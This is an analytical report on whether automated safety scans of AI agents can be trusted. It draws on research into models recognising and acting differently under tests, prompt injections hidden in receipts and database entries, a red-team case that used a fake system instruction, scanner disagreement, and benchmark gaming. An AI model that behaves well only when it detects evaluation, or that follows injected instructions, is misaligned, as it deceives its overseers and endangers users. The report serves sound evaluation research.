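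Removing mentions of testing from an agent's reasoning doesn't necessarily stop it from behaving differently in tests either. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to use a harmless coding habit more often in tests. One model still used the habit 7 percentage points more often in tests when they suppressed every detected mention of testing in its reasoning. A scan vendor therefore can't rule out the problem by searching the agent's reasoning for the word "test".

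More realistic settings may not stop agents from recognising a test. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that recognition depended on how plausible the task was, not how realistic the scenario was. An agent may therefore still recognise a test in a convincing mock inbox if it contains a request that no customer would make. But real attackers also send strange requests, so if the refund agent becomes more careful whenever a message looks odd, it would also protect the shop from some real attacks.

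### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognition distorts a score only if the agent acts on it. Suppose the refund agent mishandles 8% of the requests it takes for real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 70% of the scenarios in a scan, the scan will report:

0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 8% = 3.8%

The rate for similar requests in the shop would be 8% if the agent took them all to be real. If it handled requests it recognised as tests in the same way as those it took to be real, recognition would not affect the score.

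The evidence on whether models act differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that behaviour changed little when models said they were in a test.

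Other experiments found larger effects. In one task in *Value Leakage* (2026), adding a sentence to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the influence of the models' own values on their answers. Bharadwaj summarises research by Goodfire, an AI research company, and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that some open models looked safer in tests because they recognised that they were being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal signals linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned testing less and misbehaved more.

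Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* reports that models may comply more readily with harmful requests when there seem to be no real consequences. If the refund agent can tell that the payment tool is fake, it might issue a $900 refund that it would refuse in the shop, and the scan would make it look less safe than it is.

In their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models, AI laboratories now discuss whether the models recognise tests. Anthropic reports in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being in a test much more often than earlier models did, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Anthropic had been more worried about Claude Haiku 4.5, and declined to publish full results from one set of tests because the model often recognised them (quoted in Willison, 2025).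 The set consisted of many variations on only three scenarios, a weakness that a commercial suite could easily share.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time. A few days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should also consider its findings on test recognition.

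No published study seems to have examined whether agents recognise any commercial scan or behave differently because of it. Li and colleagues covered 13 research tests. Their software is open and works with any test written for Inspect, a widely used testing framework, so a scan vendor could use it to measure recognition with some adaptation. To measure changes in behaviour, the shop could replay ordinary refund requests from its records in the scan's test environment. If the agent asks for approval much more often there than it did with real customers, the scan score probably overstates its safety.

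### What a short scan of the refund agent would miss

The table applies these findings to a scan that sends the refund agent a few hundred attacks in about an hour. Each attack is a separate conversation of up to ten messages, and the agent has only mock tools. The answers in the table are estimates, since nobody has tested this agent.

| Plausible failure | Would the scan find it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
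| A customer talks the agent into a $900 refund | Probably | One conversation is enough |
| White text in a receipt triggers a refund | Probably | The scan only has to plant text in an attachment |
| The agent pays nine refunds of $99 | Sometimes | The attacker must change tactics, and the judge must add up the refunds |
| The agent refunds the wrong one of two matching orders | Rarely | Nobody is attacking, and the mock search may return only one order |
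| The agent pays before checking that the goods came back | Rarely | The judge may not look for missing steps |
| A false refund policy saved in one chat affects later ones | Only with a special memory test | The test needs at least two sessions |
| A colleague refunds an order while the agent is handling it, so the shop pays twice | No | The mock records don't change during the test |
| An update changes what the payment plug-in does | No | The scan never uses the real plug-in |
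| The agent stops asking for approval late in a long task | No | The conversations are too short |
| A misleading summary persuades the human approver | No | The scan has no approver |
| The agent is more careful with test messages than with customers | No | The scan has nothing to compare its results with |

Some of these gaps are easy to close once someone has thought of them. The shop could add a second pair of shoes to the mock order search and check which pair the agent refunds. It could also make the payment software block double refunds, whatever the agent does. To catch failures that build up over a long task, it would have to run longer tests or check the agent's real work.

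## Reports from scans in use

A scan can also produce a misleading score because its attacks never reach the agent. This happened to Joel Hans, head of content at the networking company ngrok, whose first AI agent read recent changes to a software project and explained their value to users. In ngrok's *How Vijil built a trust layer for my first AI agent*, Hans describes scanning the agent with Vijil, a platform that tests agents for reliability, security and safety. The agent scored 97.56 for security.

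Hans thought this was suspiciously good and read Vijil's explanations for the failed tests. One test had told the agent to extract GPS coordinates from employees' phones, and the agent had replied with "unrelated information" instead of refusing. Hans checked the logs and found that the agent was ignoring Vijil's messages and sending only its own default prompt to the language model, so it explained code changes whatever message it received.

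After Hans changed the code so that the messages reached the model, the score fell to 95.51. The scan was now testing the agent, which was no less safe than before. A two-point drop could also be chance variation between runs, so the logs are better evidence of the fault than the change in score.

Vijil's explanations were useful here because the score alone would have hidden the problem. The verdict where Hans found the clue was doubtful, though, because the test was meant to detect obedience to a harmful command and the agent hadn't obeyed.

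An agent that ignores every message can evidently score above 97, so a buyer should check that the test messages reached the agent. One of Vijil's test messages asked for the capital of France, and an answer about code changes would have revealed the fault immediately. A scan vendor could also scan a dummy program that always returns the same harmless sentence. If the dummy scores 97, the same score for the refund agent is very little evidence that the agent is safe.

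Vijil builds ngrok's software into its own product, and the post ends by recommending Vijil, so it isn't an independent review. But Hans reports an embarrassing mistake, which makes the account more believable.

### A travel agent with one main guardrail

*Securing AI agents* (2026), by the consulting firm Milliman, describes a test of an agent the firm built for the purpose, a fictional travel assistant for Cornwall, in south-west England. A guardrail checked whether each request was about travel there. If it was, a supervising model split the request into tasks and passed them to tools, including a weather service and a hotel database.

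The guardrail stopped direct requests for anything else, such as a recipe for boeuf bourguignon. But when a user asked for a Python script to connect a hotel booking to a calendar, with a function that returned the recipe, the agent wrote the script, including the full recipe.

DeepKeep, an Israeli company that sells both red teaming and guardrails, then attacked the agent through its public interface, without seeing its code. Software ran attacks at scale, and researchers handled the harder multi-turn attacks by hand. They reported nine findings. In the most serious ones, the agent:

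- inserted fake records and added a column to the hotel database
- gave out booking details of a supposed third party without any check
- confirmed a free night for a user who combined a fake system instruction with a story of personal hardship.

Milliman's nine findings fall under six of the ten OWASP headings, and four of the nine are tool misuse, yet Milliman concludes that the guardrail failed across "virtually the entire OWASP taxonomy". Some findings fit their headings only loosely. For example, an invented horror story about tourists is listed under "rogue agents". Milliman doesn't give the number of attempts or separate the automated findings from the manual ones, so readers can't tell what an automated scan would have found alone.

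Afterwards, Milliman tested DeepKeep's firewall on the messages that users send to the agent. The firewall blocked 94% of attacks and 4% of legitimate requests, but Milliman doesn't say how many of each it tried. Milliman recommends further controls on tool calls and replies, and continuous monitoring, but doesn't report building them or repeating the nine attacks.

Another of Milliman's examples shows why those controls matter. A hotel owner adds a false notice to the hotel's database entry saying that rival hotels have lost their licences. When a customer later asks which hotels are available, the agent recommends only the owner's hotel. A firewall that checks the customer's message would not flag it, because the message itself is harmless.

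### Badges in skill directories

Public directories of skills, the packaged instructions that agents can load, provide much more data than these two cases. ClawHub is the directory for OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. Vercel's directory, skills.sh, shows security badges from the companies Gen, Socket and Snyk. According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the directory leaves skills flagged as malicious out of its search results and warns anyone who opens their pages directly.

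Most of these scanners check configurations. Like AIRQ, they don't attack a running agent, but they raise the same question of how far to trust an automated verdict.

Badges can differ even when scanners detect the same thing. On May 6, 2026, Snyk and Gen audited one skill in the same minute, and both flagged that it lets an agent read outside content that could contain hostile instructions. Skills.sh's *vercel-skill* (2026) shows a "Warn" from Snyk, which rated the skill medium risk, and a "Pass" from Gen, which rated it safe. In skills.sh's *vercel-automation* (2026), Socket's badge is "Fail" for high-severity malware, although the explanation below it mentions no "obvious malware indicators".

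Gen has also judged Snyk's software in two different ways. In February, Gen failed a skill partly because it installed Snyk's tool, which was not on Gen's list of trusted sources, as skills.sh's *snyk* (2026) shows. In April, Gen called Snyk a well-known security provider and passed a different skill that installed the same tool, according to skills.sh's *performing-sca-dependency-scanning-with-snyk* (2026).

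Another directory gave 0 out of 100 to a skill that checks other skills for security problems. At least some of the "critical" issues in agentskill.sh's *skills-audit* (2026) are lines where the skill lists dangerous commands to look for.

### How often scanners disagree

Three studies each compared scanners across a large part of a directory. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five on skills.sh: the three that supply its badges, one from Cisco, and one the team built with GPT-5.3. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) and *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) each compared three on ClawHub.

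| Study | Who ran it | Skills | Flagged by at least one scanner | Flagged by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Austrian universities | 27,111 | 8,402 (31%) | 33 |
| Koc and colleagues | OpenClaw Foundation, which runs ClawHub, and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners | 67,453 | 35,600 (53%) | 468 |
| Xiong and Zhang | Monash University | 61,990 | 24,148 (39%) | 446 |

Some of this disagreement is expected because the scanners look for different things. In Koc and colleagues' study, VirusTotal ran about 70 antivirus engines on the files in each skill, and a second scanner searched for dangerous patterns in code and text. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, looked for risky instructions and excessive powers. SkillSpector flagged 49% of skills, compared with 8% for VirusTotal and 7% for the pattern search.

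With rates that far apart, the three could not all have flagged many of the same skills. If each had flagged skills at random at its own rate, all three would have flagged about 0.25% of them. They actually agreed on 0.69%, which is more than chance but still very little. Three passes therefore mean that three different checks found nothing, which is weaker evidence than three confirmations that a skill is safe.

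### Harmful skills missed, harmless skills flagged

Xiong and Zhang checked the scanners' results by having two people review 180 skills from a pool of 276 whose files could be matched exactly to the scanned versions. A scanner based on a language model caught 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a flag, VirusTotal caught 25%, and a rule-based scanner caught 22%. Of the skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers thought 24% deserved a flag. But they flagged anything that needed a closer look, not just malicious skills, so this was a harsh test for an antivirus service like VirusTotal.

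*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by University of Utah researchers, reports a larger test of six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Skill directories use four of the six. ClawHub's rule-based scanner never blocked a harmless skill, but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. The best directory scanner, made by Cisco and paired with the language model Qwen3.6, missed 4.9% of malicious skills and flagged 17.8% of harmless ones. A free community tool called skill-vetter did better overall with the same model, missing 7.0% of malicious skills and flagging 6.3% of harmless ones.

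The team couldn't examine the Gen, Snyk and Socket scanners because they run as closed services. SkillsMP, a directory that indexes more than four million skill files, has no scanner.

False alarms are a bigger problem in a real directory than in this test, because most real skills are harmless. Suppose 200 of 10,000 skills are malicious. At the rates Yang and colleagues measured, Cisco's scanner would catch 190 of them and flag about 1,740 harmless skills, so about one flag in ten would be correct. With skill-vetter, the share would be a little under one in four.

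Ordinary behaviour caused many of the false alarms. One scanner blocked a skill that makes phone calls because the skill sent its access key to the service that had issued it. In 324 of 412 misses by AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's scanner, the software had detected the threat and then dismissed it.

Comparing a flagged skill with the software project it came from can clear up many false alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues used a language model to do this for 2,887 cases that both Cisco's scanner and their own had flagged. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The others could still be malicious, since an attacker can write a respectable-looking project around a malicious skill. Two reviewers checked 18 of the flagged projects and found all 18 harmless, but with a sample this small, up to 15% of the flagged projects could still be malicious.

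### One scanner, very different results

Cisco's skill scanner has done very well in some studies and very badly in others. The table combines results from Yang and colleagues, *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) and *SkillSentry* (2026).

| Study | Cisco's scanner used | Harmful skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
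| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Local checks only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rules only | 36% | 12% |
| Yang and colleagues | A language model as well (three tried) | 88–95% | 17–18% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Default settings | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | A small language model as well | 85% | 67% |
| *SkillSentry* | A language model as well | 97% | 54% |

Some of the variation comes from how the studies counted flags. Truong-Le and colleagues, using the default settings, counted a skill as flagged if it triggered any alert, while Yang and colleagues counted only findings of high or critical severity. The studies also used different skills, and the Truong-Le test was fairly small, with 80 malicious skills and 60 harmless ones. A vendor could truthfully quote the 97% or the 1.1%, but no row of the table has both figures.

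Researchers who build a scanner tend to report that it does best. Truong-Le and colleagues, one of whom works for Jiffy Labs, developed a method that caught 85% of malicious skills and flagged only 8% of harmless ones. *SkillSentry* and *Scan Before You Install* (2026) also introduce scanners that outperform existing ones on their main measures. In *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), the makers of AI-Infra-Guard report that it caught nearly all the harmful skills in their own benchmark when they used the strongest models. Yang and colleagues tested it with other models and a wider mix of skills, and found that it caught between 80% and 88% of the harmful ones.

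*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner for MCP servers on 1,907 sessions. It flagged 15.9% of the cases with tampering and 16.3% of those without, so it was no better than guessing. The scanner checks only the list of tools that a server advertises, so it can't detect a change in the code behind them. *VIPER-MCP* (2026), which presents a competing tool, also attributes a Cisco scanner's false alarms to judging tools by their descriptions.

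### Faults found in time and incidents after clean scans

Scanning finds real attacks. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues scanned 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, and manually confirmed 76 malicious ones. Some stole passwords or installed backdoors, and at least eight were still available to install when the team published its results. The team, which works for Snyk, a company that sells scanning, reports that all 76 triggered its malicious-code detector. But the team found them by reviewing skills that its scans had already flagged, so the figure doesn't show how many malicious skills the scans missed.

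A smaller example comes from *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library of skills for researchers that publishes its scan results. Eleven of its 163 skills have at least one critical finding. Eight of those match a pattern that the maintainers consider a false alarm, in which a skill uses its own access key to call its own service. The maintainers judged another finding to be genuine and fixed the problem. Finding one real fault may justify reading many false alarms, especially when the scan takes little effort to run.

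It is harder to find a public account of a commercial scan that stopped a dangerous agent from reaching customers. Hans's agent was a personal project, and Milliman's was a demonstration.

The best-known incident after clean scans involves Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. In early 2026, the security company CodeWall used an AI agent to break into it. According to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*, the agent gained full access to the live database through SQL injection, in which an attacker puts database commands into ordinary input. Lilli handled the values in each request safely, but not the field names.

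CodeWall says McKinsey's own scanners had found nothing in more than two years. It also told The Stack that OWASP ZAP, a widely used web scanner, had missed the flaw. McKinsey confirmed that someone had alerted it to a vulnerability, but the claims about the scanners come from CodeWall, which sells automated attack testing as an alternative. The scanners were ordinary security tools, not AI agent scanners. A scan that only sent chat messages to Lilli would probably also have missed the flaw, which was in the web software around the model.

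No public incident seems to involve an agent known to have scored well on a commercial scan beforehand. The LiteLLM case concerns audits rather than scans, since its security certificates came through the compliance company Delve. Malicious skills remain in the skill directories, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) reports finding 82 that hid their purpose, but it is unclear how many of them had passed a scan.

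The lack of known incidents involving high-scoring agents is weak evidence that high scores prevent incidents, because most scan results are private. An agent vendor that suffers a breach has little reason to publish its earlier good score, and one that fixes a serious fault before launch may not want customers to know that the agent nearly launched with it. Companies that sell security products, however, benefit from publishing both the faults they found and the ones their competitors missed.

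Case reports can show that a scan caught or missed a particular fault, but not how often either happens. Measuring that would require recording the scores of many agents at launch and counting later incidents for all of them, including agents that had none. Insurers may be in the best position to do this, since they could ask for a score before selling a policy and would later see the claims.

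## What sellers and buyers gain from a high score

Once insurers and customers ask for a safety score, an agent vendor has a reason to raise it. The vendor could make the agent safer, fix only the faults that the scan tests for, or run several scans and show customers the best result. Economists have modeled similar choices by used-car sellers, teachers and bond issuers, and these models help show when demand for scores will lead to safer agents.

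### Buyers who can't judge quality

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains what can happen when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. In its example, used cars are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 2. Each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times as much to a buyer, so every sale could benefit both sides. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at the same price. If that price is 1, only people whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth only 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. The same problem arises at every other price, so nobody buys a car.

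An accurate test could revive part of this market. Suppose it identifies the cars with a quality above 1. Their average quality is 1.5, which is worth 2.25 to a buyer, so all of them could sell at a price of 2. Even a crude pass mark is therefore valuable to honest sellers, as long as bad products can't get it.

Akerlof describes other remedies. A guarantee makes the seller bear the risk, and a brand name lets disappointed customers punish the seller by buying less in future. Diplomas and licences also reduce uncertainty, but Akerlof points out that the issuer must be credible.

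The assumption that sellers know more than buyers is partly true of AI agents. The refund agent's vendor has seen its own test results and the agent's failures at other shops. But the agent can also have weaknesses that nobody has found yet. The car example also treats quality as fixed, whereas a vendor can keep changing its agent after learning what the scan tests for.

### Effort follows the reward

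*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs in which an employer can measure only part of the work. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills much better than curiosity or creative thinking, so this bonus may lead teachers to neglect the rest.

Their model gives a formula for the best bonus. It is simplest when the teacher doesn't mind an uncertain income:

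Best bonus = value of tested work − (untested work crowded out × value of untested work)

Suppose an extra hour of a teacher's tested work is worth $100, and an extra hour of untested work is worth $200. If each hour of tested work reduces untested work by 0.4 hours, the best bonus for tested work is 100 − 0.4 × 200, or $20 an hour. If each hour of tested work instead makes untested work easier, so the teacher does 0.4 hours more of it, the best bonus is $180 an hour.

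Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that it can be best to pay no bonus. They prove this for a building contractor whose punctuality can be measured but whose attention to detail can't. They assume that punctuality and attention to detail compete for the contractor's time, that the job is worthless without attention to detail, and that the contractor will do some work without a bonus.

The model only partly fits an agent vendor. The vendor's engineers have limited time, at least in the months before a launch, and many would fix a dangerous fault without a reward. But an agent with untested faults can still be useful, so the model doesn't imply that buyers should ignore scores altogether. In the model, a single employer sets the bonus, but no single shop decides how much a safety score is worth to an agent vendor. Even if one shop ignores the score, the vendor may pursue it for its other customers.

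The paper suggests two remedies that don't require a better test. An employer can restrict what a worker does and can give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. An agent vendor could likewise make one team responsible for the scan results and give another team its own budget to look for faults the scan doesn't cover.

Such rewards can make the score a less reliable measure, an effect known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Goodhart's original, which is that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when people use it for control.

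Vendors with careful engineers may at first have both higher scan scores and fewer of the faults that the scan doesn't test for. A buyer could then use the score as a sign of general care. If high scores begin to increase sales, careless vendors will also fix the faults the scan tests for, and the score will become a poorer guide to the others.

A measure used as a target loses its value only if people can improve it without improving what it stands for, so the popular version of Goodhart's law is too strong. If an agent can pass a test for unauthorised $900 refunds only by ceasing to make them, its vendor does no harm by aiming at the test.

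### A budget for six repairs

A vendor's choices depend on who pays for its agent's mistakes. In an invented example, a vendor knows of 12 faults in its refund agent but can repair only six before launch. The scan tests for six of the 12.

| Type of fault | Annual loss to the shop from each fault | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | $30,000, $20,000, $10,000, $6,000, $4,000, $2,000 | $72,000 |
| Untested | $40,000, $25,000, $15,000, $8,000, $5,000, $3,000 | $96,000 |

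Each tested fault that the vendor repairs raises the score and brings in $12,000 of extra sales. Suppose first that the shop's purchasing manager sees only the score, and that the losses fall on another department. The vendor repairs all six tested faults and gets a perfect score. The shop then loses $96,000 a year, down from $168,000 with no repairs. If the vendor had instead repaired the six faults that cost the shop the most, the shop would lose only $28,000.

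Even if the purchasing manager also bears the losses, nothing changes unless the manager can trace them to the agent and make the vendor pay, for example by claiming on a guarantee or cancelling the contract. The table shows how the vendor's behavior depends on the share of the losses it expects to bear.

| Vendor's share of the losses | Tested faults repaired | Untested faults repaired | Shop's annual losses before compensation |
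|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 0 | $96,000 |
| 50% | 5 | 1 | $58,000 |
| 100% | 4 | 2 | $37,000 |
| 100%, with no extra sales from the score | 3 | 3 | $28,000 |

The vendor won't repair even the worst untested fault unless it bears about 32% of the losses. With a smaller share, it earns more by repairing a tested fault that costs the shop $2,000 than an untested one that costs $40,000.

The highest score goes with the largest losses here because the vendor always makes exactly six repairs. In a real market, the vendor could also score low by making no repairs, so a buyer shouldn't treat a low score as a good sign.

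Some repairs fix both tested and untested faults. Suppose the $30,000 tested fault is that customers can talk the agent into large refunds, and the $40,000 untested fault is that the agent stops asking for approval late in long tasks. A refund limit in the payment software could fix both. A vendor that cared only about its score would then reduce the shop's losses to $56,000 instead of $96,000.

The scan vendor could also choose six of the 12 faults at random after the agent vendor has finished its repairs. Every repair would then bring in the same sales on average, so an agent vendor that bore even a tiny share of the losses would repair the six faults that cause the largest losses. But this works only if the scan can test for all 12.

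### When the rated company pays

A company that issues a bond usually pays an agency to rate the risk that it won't repay. After many top-rated investments collapsed in 2007 and 2008, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) modelled this arrangement in *The Credit Ratings Game*. In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and an agency receives an imperfect signal of which it is. The agency proposes a rating to the issuer, which pays only if it wants the rating published. Some investors take ratings at face value, while others understand the agency's motives.

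An agency that inflates a rating earns its fee now but damages its reputation if the investment later fails. It is more likely to inflate ratings when more investors are trusting, when the damage to its reputation would be smaller, or when the issuer is a large or regular customer. Competition can make this worse because the issuer can approach two agencies and buy only the better rating. The market worked less efficiently with two agencies than with one over a broad range of conditions.

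Letting issuers choose among ratings can mislead investors even if every agency is honest. Bolton and colleagues cite a 2009 model by Skreta and Veldkamp in which agencies always report truthfully, but noisier ratings make it easier for issuers to shop for a good one. The same could happen with safety scores. Suppose an agent deserves 80 out of 100, and unbiased scans give scores that vary around 80 with a standard deviation of 5. The best of three scans will average about 84. If the standard deviation is 10, the best of three will average more than 88.

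Agent scans differ from credit ratings in how scan vendors charge. Customers often pay by subscription or per scan, so the scan vendor is paid whatever the result. This removes one reason to inflate scores, although a customer who dislikes the result may not renew. Agent scans are much more like credit ratings in how easily bad results can be hidden, since an agent vendor can usually choose which scan reports to show a buyer.

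Bolton and colleagues give the example of pension fund managers who trust ratings because their pay depends little on how the investments perform. A purchasing manager who needs an answer for a security questionnaire may be in a similar position. A shop that scans its own agent doesn't fit the model, because it pays for the test and also suffers if the agent fails.

The paper recommends that issuers pay before they see a rating, that agencies disclose every rating, and that regulators oversee the methods. In the model, advance payment stops agencies from inflating ratings but doesn't stop issuers from shopping around, so disclosure is needed too. Bolton and colleagues warn that guaranteed fees may also weaken an agency's incentive to improve its methods. Since many scan customers already pay in advance, disclosure is the more useful reform here. It would need to cover every company's scans,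 not just every run of one scan.

### Who gains from which result

A company that sells both scans and guardrails can profit from a bad score. Since January 2026, Palo Alto Networks has used its scan reports to recommend settings in its own runtime security product for each kind of weakness found, such as turning on protection against prompt injection. The company also suggests other measures in the reports and ranks them by how effective and practical they are.

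Selling both the scan and a guardrail gives the company an incentive to find too many faults, the opposite of the rating agencies' problem. The company may also want a second scan to show that its guardrail worked, which is easier if the guardrail is particularly good at blocking the scan's stored attacks. Customers do benefit from getting a possible fix with each finding, and they can use another company's scan to check whether the fix works.

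Start-ups may need a good score to make a sale. *Introducing Lamb-Bench* (Zabihi, 2025) describes sales that stall on security questionnaires because the sellers have no accepted way to prove that their products are safe. Zabihi runs Superagent, which ranks models by a "Safety Score" and offers tailored tests of customers' agents. Customers can use the results to find weaknesses and to persuade buyers. Their sales teams would prefer an easier test than the one that would most help their engineers.

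None of the 24 models in Superagent's first ranking scored above 90%, and Zabihi concludes that businesses need extra layers of protection. The score averages a model's results for resistance to hostile prompts, data protection and factual accuracy. Data protection had the lowest average, at 57%. In Zabihi's example of a data protection test, a user gives the model a social security number and then asks what it was. Repeating the number is hardly a leak, since the user just supplied it. Factual accuracy includes physics questions, so better knowledge of physics could raise a model's Safety Score.

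OpenAI's interests differ because it both sells agents and owns Promptfoo. Building Promptfoo's tests into its Frontier platform should help developers find faults early, when they are cheaper to fix. OpenAI also promised reports to help customers document their testing and meet compliance requirements.

A strict test could delay the launch of agents on Frontier, OpenAI's own platform. But OpenAI also has a reason to be strict, since a serious failure on Frontier could hurt its business more than it would hurt an outside scan vendor. A buyer who wants an independent opinion still needs one from a company that doesn't sell the platform.

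Some buyers mainly want proof that they have been careful. Palo Alto Networks offers a PDF report for executives, with an AI-written summary, and suggests using it in board meetings or to "demonstrate the effectiveness of your security controls". Such a report can help a board understand real risks. It can also protect a manager from blame after an incident, even if nobody acted on the findings.

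A manager who wants that protection and the agent vendor may both prefer a cheap scan and a good score. If so, neither has much reason to ask for a harder test. The shop's customers, whose money and personal data are at risk, have no part in the purchase. An insurer has a stronger interest in accuracy because it pays for the losses. This is part of the thinking behind AIUC-1.

### What could keep scores honest

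A scan vendor with a long-term business has a reputation to protect. Cole and Cooley (2014), in *Rating Agencies*, argue that reputation can keep credit ratings sound even when issuers pay for them. Suppose a scan vendor would earn $50,000 by inflating a score but lose $1 million in future business if caught. Inflating the score would then lose money on average if the chance of getting caught were more than 5%.

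That chance depends on whether anyone can check the score later. Elamin's *Believe Only What You See* compares two models of a rating agency that serves the market indefinitely. The agency has no lasting incentive to reveal what it knows if nobody can ever verify its ratings, but if there is any chance of verification, an agency that cares enough about its future will reveal everything. Elamin uses this difference to explain why ratings worked for ordinary bonds but failed for complex financial products.

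Buyers can only partly verify a safety score. They can repeat the scan, but they seldom learn whether agents with high scores had fewer incidents later. In another model, Piccolo and Shapiro (2022), in *Credit Ratings and Market Information*, found that trading in credit risk keeps rating agencies more accurate because market prices reveal their mistakes. There is no comparable market in the risk that an AI agent will fail. If insurers published their prices alongside safety scores, those prices could reveal some of the mistakes in the scores.

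Repeat customers also put pressure on agent vendors. A shop that renews its contract every year will notice if the agent often refunds the wrong pair of shoes, but it is less likely to learn in time about a rare fault, such as one that could expose the whole customer database. Repeat business can also make a tester more lenient, as in the ratings model. Bolton and colleagues cite a study by He, Qian and Strahan that found agencies gave better ratings to large issuers of complex investments.

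Open-source tools let buyers test an agent without relying on anyone else's report, and let outsiders examine the attacks. They also let the agent vendor practise on the same attacks as often as it likes. A buyer can counter this by adding scenarios the vendor hasn't seen.

The *AgentShield Benchmark* ranks guardrail products on 537 test cases and lets companies take part without revealing their software. A company first submits a cryptographic fingerprint of its model. The organiser then reveals a random number that selects the cases, and the company runs them on its own computers and returns signed results. This is meant to stop the company from swapping models or choosing easy cases after the test begins, but it can't stop a company from tuning its product to the cases beforehand if it has access to them.

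The benchmark also discourages products from blocking everything. A product that blocks half of legitimate requests loses about 16 points out of 100. Deepset's second-place model lost almost 11 points this way. Agent scans could use a similar penalty.

Many of these problems disappear when a developer uses a scan privately to find faults. Hans, at ngrok, investigated a score above 97 because a broken test was no use to him. If his job had been to sell the agent, he might not have questioned the score. A company could let its developers run difficult scans in private and arrange a separate test for buyers.

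### What sellers have done to improve their results

The best-documented cases here involve model rankings and antivirus tests, not commercial agent scans. They show what some companies do when test results affect sales, but not how often agent vendors do the same.

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. They found that the ranking's organisers let companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the result they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those tested for the separate ranking of models that handle images. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete in the same ranking.

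To see how much this could help, the team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. A company could therefore gain several places by publishing only the higher score. The margins of error overlapped in both cases, so the experiment doesn't show that the larger model's higher-scoring version was better.

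The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues report that in simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Elsewhere in the paper, they report a gain of about 50 points for 20 versions. If the scores were normally distributed, the first figure would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

Arena, which runs the ranking, objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in. It adds that private testing is open to every company and helps companies find their best models. In response to the criticism, it planned to label some scores as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release.

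That defence is reasonable for a ranking that keeps collecting votes, but it doesn't work for an agent scan if the vendor chooses its best report and nobody tests the agent again.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on different mixtures of data, keeping the total amount of training the same. As the share of data from Chatbot Arena rose from zero to 70%, the models' win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models benefited little on other tasks. Arena replies that ArenaHard is a poor stand-in for its ranking because it uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. But many agent scans also use fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is more relevant to them than to Chatbot Arena.

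Meta also submitted a version of Llama 4 to Chatbot Arena that differed from the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Chatbot Arena's organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to appeal to human voters. The Decoder reports that Meta later acknowledged this, and that the ordinary version did significantly worse. An agent vendor could similarly give its agent very cautious settings for a scan and more permissive ones for customers.

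A score can also rise without any tuning. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety tests across dozens of models and found that many of the scores correlated closely with general ability and the computing power used in training. A developer could therefore present a more capable model as progress on safety. An agent vendor might raise its score by switching to a newer model, without fixing the agent's own weaknesses. If the new model resists attacks better, the improvement is real, but it isn't evidence that the vendor has become more careful.

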